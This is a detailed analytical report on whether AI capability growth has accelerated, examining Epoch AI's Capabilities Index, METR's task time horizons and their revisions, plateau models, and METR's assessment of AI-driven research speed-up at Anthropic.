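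A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The fit ignores release dates and training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. It determines only the relative gaps between models, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the size of a point. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

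Benchmarks' slopes vary a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rose steadily, scores would therefore rise much faster on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. This makes a series of quickly beaten benchmarks poor evidence of acceleration until someone has estimated their slopes.

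A single number per model also omits relative strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Several of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

### How soon a speed-up would show

The Rosetta Stone paper used simulated data to test whether such an index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration, for example if AI began to automate AI research. A typical run simulated 600 models spread over ten years, with capability rising steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores too close to 0% or 100% were dropped. The test then estimated capability from the remaining scores alone, fitted a line with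 one bend to the record-setting models, and raised an alarm if the slope increased by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

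The method also raised many false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in ten contained a doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations to investigate by other means.

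### A bend in seventeen records

In real data, the same procedure found a near-doubling in the rate of progress, dated to April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of the paper's units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI scale. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 reduced the speed-up to about 1.7 times and moved it to mid-2024.

In December 2025 Epoch AI published a separate analysis of 149 models released over the previous four years. It kept the 17 that had set a new record on the index, fitted a continuous line with one bend to their scores, and tested 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, and the record rose 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

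The evidence for a bend was fairly modest. The BIC, for which lower is better, was 47.0 for the bent line and 50.4 for a straight one. Epoch AI counted the freely chosen date of the bend as one parameter. Counting it as two would raise the bent line's BIC to 49.8, only 0.6 below the straight line's. Epoch AI left the comparison with smooth curves for later. A parabola fitted to the same 17 records has a BIC of about 48.6, so the bent line beats this gradual curve by less than two points.

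Growth before April 2024 was also very uneven. A line through the first five records, from December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, rises by nearly 15 points a year, about as fast as after the break. The record then rose by less than one point in almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus came out at the end of February 2024. The average of 8 points a year combines this fast stretch and the pause that followed. The apparent start of a new growth regime could therefore be the end of a lull after GPT-4.

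The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. Gopher, the DeepMind model that starts the series, scores 104 (interval 82 to 110), and GPT-3.5 scores 119 (interval 104 to 122). Epoch AI urges caution about its estimates for models from before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out does not change its conclusions much. However, a series that starts with GPT-4 starts with the lull, so it would be expected to show an acceleration.

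### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, was a much more thorough test. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics built from individual questions in several benchmarks
- a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML

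To each of these, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, listed here roughly from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and a separate one for all others |
| Line with an optional bend | BIC decides whether to add a bend, and the data decide where |
| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
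| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available each day. The fourth did the same but drew a sloping line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

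Epoch AI then tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted the curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later observations, added one observation to the fit and repeated the test. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also reran the comparison after dropping single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, and treated any curve that won at least 5% of these trials as nearly as good as the best one.

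The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of these measures, so the test is good evidence against a single straight line but does not determine the form of the acceleration. The time horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means faster than exponential growth.

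On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. Epoch AI adds that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

Even where the reasoning split won, it benefited from hindsight. For the ECI, the first fits used data up to June 2024, when nobody outside the laboratories could have fitted a line for reasoning models. Epoch AI also chose its eight curves in 2026, knowing how the series had developed.

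### From a date to a class of model

In December 2025, Epoch AI divided the record at a date. By April 2026 it was instead separating reasoning models from others, though the two classes existed side by side for several months. It still used this division in November 2026, when it put growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

Taken literally, the estimated dates put the break before the reasoning models that supposedly caused it. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the best estimate of the break's date. The 90% interval for that date ends in August.

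The shape of the fitted line may explain part of the mismatch. A continuous line cannot jump, so if the data jump, the fitted line starts to rise more steeply before they do. In the data behind the November figures, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, and the two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A bend in April is therefore about what a continuous fit would produce from a jump in September.

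But non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024. The figure of 6 points a year comes from ten record-setting models, the first of which, GPT-4, is almost a year older than the second. The scores of the other nine rise by about 11 points a year between February 2024 and February 2025. Dropping GPT-4 is a post hoc choice, but it shows how much the lull of 2023 lowers the 6-point figure. On this reading, progress sped up in early 2024 with non-reasoning models, and reasoning models then brought a jump of about 5 points and a somewhat steeper slope.

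The sorting rule makes the question harder to settle. Epoch AI treats every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning unless it is one of seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two lines therefore overlap for less than six months, and outside that window a model's release date determines its class. The April report also acknowledges that the two classes are not clearly separated. Within a few months, developers began using more computing to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

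Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary model, in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, which it made by training V3's base model to reason. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took less than a fifth more compute in total and scored 6.6 points higher, or about a year's progress at the slower rate. This is strong evidence that training a model to reason raises its score, but it doesn't show whether later reasoning models will improve faster than ordinary ones would have.

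The faster rate itself has held up on new data. When Epoch AI published its December analysis, Gemini 3 Pro held the record, with a score that is now 153.1. Growth of 15.5 points a year from that model's release would give about 162 by 9 June 2026, while the old rate of 8.3 would give about 158. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. No model released over the next two months beat that score, but it was still within the range that Epoch AI's trend gave for mid-August.

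### What a point measures

A more basic objection is that there is no good scale for capability. Test scores have no natural zero, and they rank models far more reliably than they measure the distances between them. Showing that progress has accelerated requires measuring those distances.

The distances between ECI scores depend on the assumed S-curve. On any given benchmark, the S-curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. The Rosetta Stone paper also tests a formula in which scores rise in a straight line until they reach 100%, which makes the first gain more than three times as large as the second. The two formulas performed about equally well in cross-validation and explained 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. The data therefore cannot show which set of distances is right.

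Epoch AI's *FAQ* concedes that the scale is arbitrary and the absolute slopes meaningless, but holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a relative change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It also notes that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, so the same models show linear progress in points and exponential progress in hours.

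The second part of Epoch AI's reply is stronger. A sharp corner remains under any smooth rescaling of the points, though a gentle bend may not. But it is hard to tell a corner from a curve with these 17 records, so the reply is a weaker defense of the finding than it would be with cleaner data.

Even if distances on the index were perfect, they would measure only how well models do on benchmarks, and usefulness at work could follow a different curve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch AI staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI.

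### Whether the measures agree for the same reason

Three of the four measures in the April report show an acceleration, but all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This makes those subjects convenient for reinforcement learning, and developers have said they are targeting them. Epoch AI warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that mathematics drives the top of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks.

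Subject matter alone can't explain the acceleration, because WeirdML is also a programming test and showed none. Its results fit the view that models improved fastest under the conditions their developers trained them for.

The apparent acceleration could also come from the way analysts combine tests. The three measures that show an acceleration each combine several sets of questions or tasks, whereas WeirdML is a single benchmark that covers a wide range of ability. Of the 39 benchmarks listed in the Rosetta Stone paper, 17 came out by November 2023 and the other 22 on or after 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break. The newer ones include many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step work, at which reasoning models are especially good.

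A change of benchmarks could create an apparent break in the trend. The estimated gap between two models is inversely proportional to the benchmark's fitted slope, so if a new benchmark separates models twice as sharply as its fitted slope implies, the estimated gap will be twice the true one. The fitting procedure estimates each slope, but with few scores it tends to pull unusual slopes toward typical values. If newer benchmarks are sharper than older ones, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved to the newer ones. The smooth-rescaling reply does not apply here, because the distortion itself changes slope abruptly. Agreement between the ECI and the other two measures would then be weak confirmation of the break, since all three could have the same fault.

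Nobody has shown that a change of tests caused the break dated to 2024, and there is some evidence against it as a full explanation. Many older models have taken the newer tests, so the change is spread over more than one date. It is also hard to explain the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 this way, because they came out within a month of each other.

Deliberate optimisation for tests also seems to explain little. The Rosetta Stone paper compared models' scores on benchmarks for which large developers had reported results with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best results.

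Randomly removing benchmarks changed the average growth rate only moderately, from 0.55 units a year to between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the overall rise, but the researchers did not report whether the break also remained. A direct check would repeat the break test on the older and newer benchmarks separately. The older set would probably stop registering improvement first, since the best models already score near its ceiling. A better check would use a benchmark as broad as WeirdML with results from several years before September 2024, which would require someone to test the models of 2022 and 2023 under the same conditions as today's.

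## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Hours have a natural zero, unlike points on a capability index, so linear and exponential growth can be compared as descriptions of the same quantity. The time horizon has clearly not grown linearly. How fast it is growing exponentially, and whether that rate changed in 2024, is much less certain.

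### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person needs about three seconds to pick the shell script from four file names, a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer scores every task.

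To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR estimated some lengths by other means.

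METR then runs each model on the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools, and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

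People often misread these figures, and in January METR (2026) published a clarification by Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors. A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do, or that it has an even chance of success on every five-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

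### Seven months per doubling

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

The straight line did badly because horizons grew by far more per year after March 2023 than in the year before. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds and GPT-4 at about 4 minutes, and METR's data date these models to March 2022 and March 2023. If horizons had kept growing by 3.5 minutes a year, the best model of November 2025 would have reached about 13 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, is over five hours.

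The case against a hyperbola is weaker, because METR's comparison stopped in March 2025 and growth has been faster since then. In Epoch AI's later test of eight curves, several accelerating curves predicted time horizons nearly as well as the best one.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the curve more than its slope. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed attempts, tasks that few people had finished, and tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a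 factor of 2.3.

This helps in judging a common objection to the method, made in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers on unrealistic tasks. The choice of people does matter, since in Kwa and colleagues' own data, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make a few repairs to METR's software as the people who maintained it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read a five-hour horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate.

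The growth rate would be wrong if the bias changed with task length. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would underestimate the length of long tasks, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues checked whether realism changes the trend by scoring their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on tasks with more of these features than on other tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

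### What new tasks did to the rate

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of them. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and published doubling times for both the old and new task sets.

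| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the last column comes from a series that mixes old and new estimates, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old estimates. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4, in the middle of the series, and raised those for the newest models. These changes did not change the average slope but made the line less straight. Some of the extra bend may come from joining two sets of measurements.

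Measuring the same two models on new tasks changed the growth rate calculated from them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. On the old tasks their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, a 54-fold rise, or 5.74 doublings at one every 172 days. On the new tasks they were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a 91-fold rise, or 6.51 doublings at one every 151 days. About four-fifths of the difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which was nearly three years old when it was remeasured.

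Small differences like this grow with extrapolation. Two years after Opus 4.5, the horizon would be about 92 hours using the old figures and about 152 hours using the new ones.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval. This offers only limited reassurance, because the interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while most of the tasks stayed the same.

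However, the acceleration appears on both task sets, so the revision did not create it. On each set, a later starting year gives a shorter doubling time, which would not happen if growth had been steady.

### A lull, a burst and a break in early 2024

Kwa and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024. A line with one bend fits the logarithms of the record-setting horizons better than a straight line does, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and the bend falls in February or March 2024. When the fit is repeated, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, half of the bend dates fall between late February and early May 2024.

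This is less precise than it looks, because these random subsets share most of their models. Also, none of the 15 record-setting models listed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* came out between 6 November 2023 and 13 May 2024, and the date of the bend depends on where two lines meet within that six-month gap.

METR's estimates on the new tasks suggest that growth did not simply switch from one steady rate to another.

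| Stretch | Horizon | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 426 | Roughly 800 days |
| GPT-4o to o3 (April 2025) | 5 to 121 minutes | 338 | 74 days |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 121 to 320 minutes | 222 | 158 days |

Horizons barely grew for 14 months after GPT-4, then doubled about every ten weeks for nearly a year, then slowed to about half that pace. These endpoints were chosen after seeing the data, and the estimates are rough; the interval for o3, for example, runs from 74 to 201 minutes. But the doubling time of 89 days since 2024 clearly depends on starting near the end of the lull and averaging the fast and slower periods that followed. Growth was also fast before the lull, with the horizon doubling about every four months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. As with Epoch AI's index, the end of the lull after GPT-4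 explains at least part of the break.

Forecasters have proposed several causes for the faster growth. Training on human ratings of answers is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI was already using it in 2022. Reasoning models fit better, but the first came out in September 2024, when non-reasoning models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already on the faster line. An early bend does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, for the same reason as with the ECI.

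Another possibility is that developers were using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length. Some people suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming. Developers may also have selected their training data better and included more software engineering. They have published too little about their methods to settle the question. If reinforcement learning was the cause, growth should slow once it takes up a large share of training compute, because developers could no longer multiply it without greatly increasing the total.

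### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, argues that the data do not support exponential growth. Its simplest alternative is a single S-curve fitted to the horizons by release date. The best fit puts the inflection point, where the gain in minutes per year is largest, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates on the old tasks were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes.

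The paper also offers a two-part model in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

h = γ₁B(1 + γ₂R).

Here h is the horizon, B is the base ability, and R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The fit sets the constants γ₁ and γ₂. B and R follow separate S-curves, based on the idea that a new technology improves fastest soon after its introduction, and that progress across a series of such technologies can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of the same kind, horizons would then level off.

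The paper compares its curves with METR's by measuring their errors in minutes and squaring them, using the data the curves were fitted to. The last column below gives the square root of each squared-error figure.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
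| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours the single S-curve, the only one of the five fitted by minimising errors in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models account for almost all of the total. Overestimating GPT-3.5's 30 seconds by a factor of three adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and that its models have more parameters. It presents the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

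Later measurements count against the single S-curve. The paper's list of models ends with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out five days before Claude Opus 4.5. METR had already published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December. At 289 minutes on the old tasks, it was well above the implied ceiling, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes still included the ceiling. Lee lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The new tasks had raised some estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about five hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

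The original exponential trend was also too low. If task length had doubled every 196 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached 3.6 hours by 20 February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member writes that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer had guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, but soon came to think that such forecasts were too conservative.

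The two-part model is harder to judge because its plateau would appear only after about July 2026, when METR's task set could no longer measure the best models properly. Until then, its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential, so it was probably also too low in the first half of 2026.

METR replies to S-curve proposals of this kind that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously. The second point is sound, as the failed ceiling of 200 minutes illustrates. The first is weaker, since an S-curve would also show no slowing in its early part.

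### Whether ten times longer is always the same step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks. Its first statistical model replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can only rise.

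Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, partly shared with related tasks, and allows for similar outcomes across repeated runs. An AI model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's kind of curve would imply about 60% if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run each of six tasks.

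The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To compare the statistical models fairly, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates of those horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

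Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But the flat stretch raises a question about the break in 2024, because horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about two hours for o3. If horizons are literally task lengths, part of that increase fell in a range where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot.

Another of their results suggests that this cannot account for the break. They estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates shared 99.6% of their variation with METR's published horizons. METR's series therefore seems to track ability more closely than literal task length, so a bend in the series is also a bend in estimated ability. Horizons recalculated with the flexible curve would probably show an even steeper burst.

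### The sixteen-hour ceiling

A model's horizon is easiest to estimate when the model succeeds at many shorter tasks and fails at many longer ones. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models failed. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the model at the upper end of what its tasks could measure and warned that all estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

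If a model's horizon depended only on those five tasks, solving three instead of two would raise its success rate from 40% to 60%. With a β of 0.6, this would multiply its horizon by about 2.5, which is equivalent to about four months of progress if horizons double every 89 days. The real calculation uses every task, so one result matters less, but shorter tasks provide little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

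The problem had already appeared in estimates below the ceiling. At a doubling every 131 days, the interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 16 months of progress. The figures below show what each of METR's three doubling times implies if growth continued from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Doubling time | 20 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7.3 hours | 9.6 hours | 22 hours |
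| 131 days | 8.5 hours | 12.8 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days | 10.6 hours | 19 hours | 122 hours |

METR added Opus 4.6 on the first of these dates, and the model's interval includes all three figures in that date's column. A horizon above 16 hours in May would favour the fastest rate, but METR does not trust its estimates above that length. By December the three projected horizons differ by a factor of more than five, and all exceed the ceiling. The task set used until May therefore cannot show whether growth in 2026 sped up, slowed down or continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025. METR also corrected an error in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so comparisons with estimates published before then need some care.

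### Longer tasks and everyday work

METR extended its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new evaluations of public models and conclude that their capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the revised rate since 2023.

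Continued exponential growth is evidence against the plateau that the two-part model predicted, though only a few months had passed since its forecast began to differ from an exponential. Adding longer tasks also changed the measurement again, and January's much smaller change was enough to shift the growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not rise with the time humans need in the same way for tasks over 30 hours as for shorter ones. If it rises more slowly, horizons will increase sharply without much gain in ability, and if it rises faster, they will seem to stall.

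Models do worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Success rates on everyday work give a separate check on growth in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Putting these rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, so growth was continuing, but from a far lower level than on METR's tasks.

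Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's data because he looks at the horizon for 80% success. He finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The same rough calculation also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are extrapolated from two-hour tasks down to much shorter ones, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizon. But if they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. In METR's tests, the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at similar rates.

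Two success rates per month are little data for fitting a curve, and researchers may also have changed the kinds of work they give to agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. A shift towards monitoring would raise the average success rate even if the agents had not improved at any of the three.

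## Evidence from inside one company: the speed-up dated to October 2025

In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported a speed-up that had begun about a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

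### Eleven weeks of access

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

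METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because research brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of the staff on the project still came to believe one had happened, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in test scores, but little of the case for what caused it.

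### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic first published it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only as a chart, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the chart for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The set of benchmarks also changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and all the values moved slightly, as abstatisticalconsulting found in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

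METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less certain than that, and it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, both of which fall outside the interval.

The line on METR's chart steepens around October 2025. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this is also roughly when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR began its assessment ten months later, when most of the scores already existed, so the date was not a prediction. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was calculated with the date fixed, it is too narrow, for the same reason as in *TasteVal*.

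The choice of baseline matters at least as much. METR names an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. The recent line rises by about 29 AECI points a year, so a speed-up of about two implies a rate of about 15 before the break. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 20, the speed-up would be only 1.45. However, METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a speed-up of about two.

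### From one unusual model to a year of data

In the spring of 2026, the case for an acceleration depended largely on one model. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. The two scores could reflect a new growth rate or a single exceptional model.

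At the time, Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but credited human researchers, not AI, according to hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The notes also warn that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

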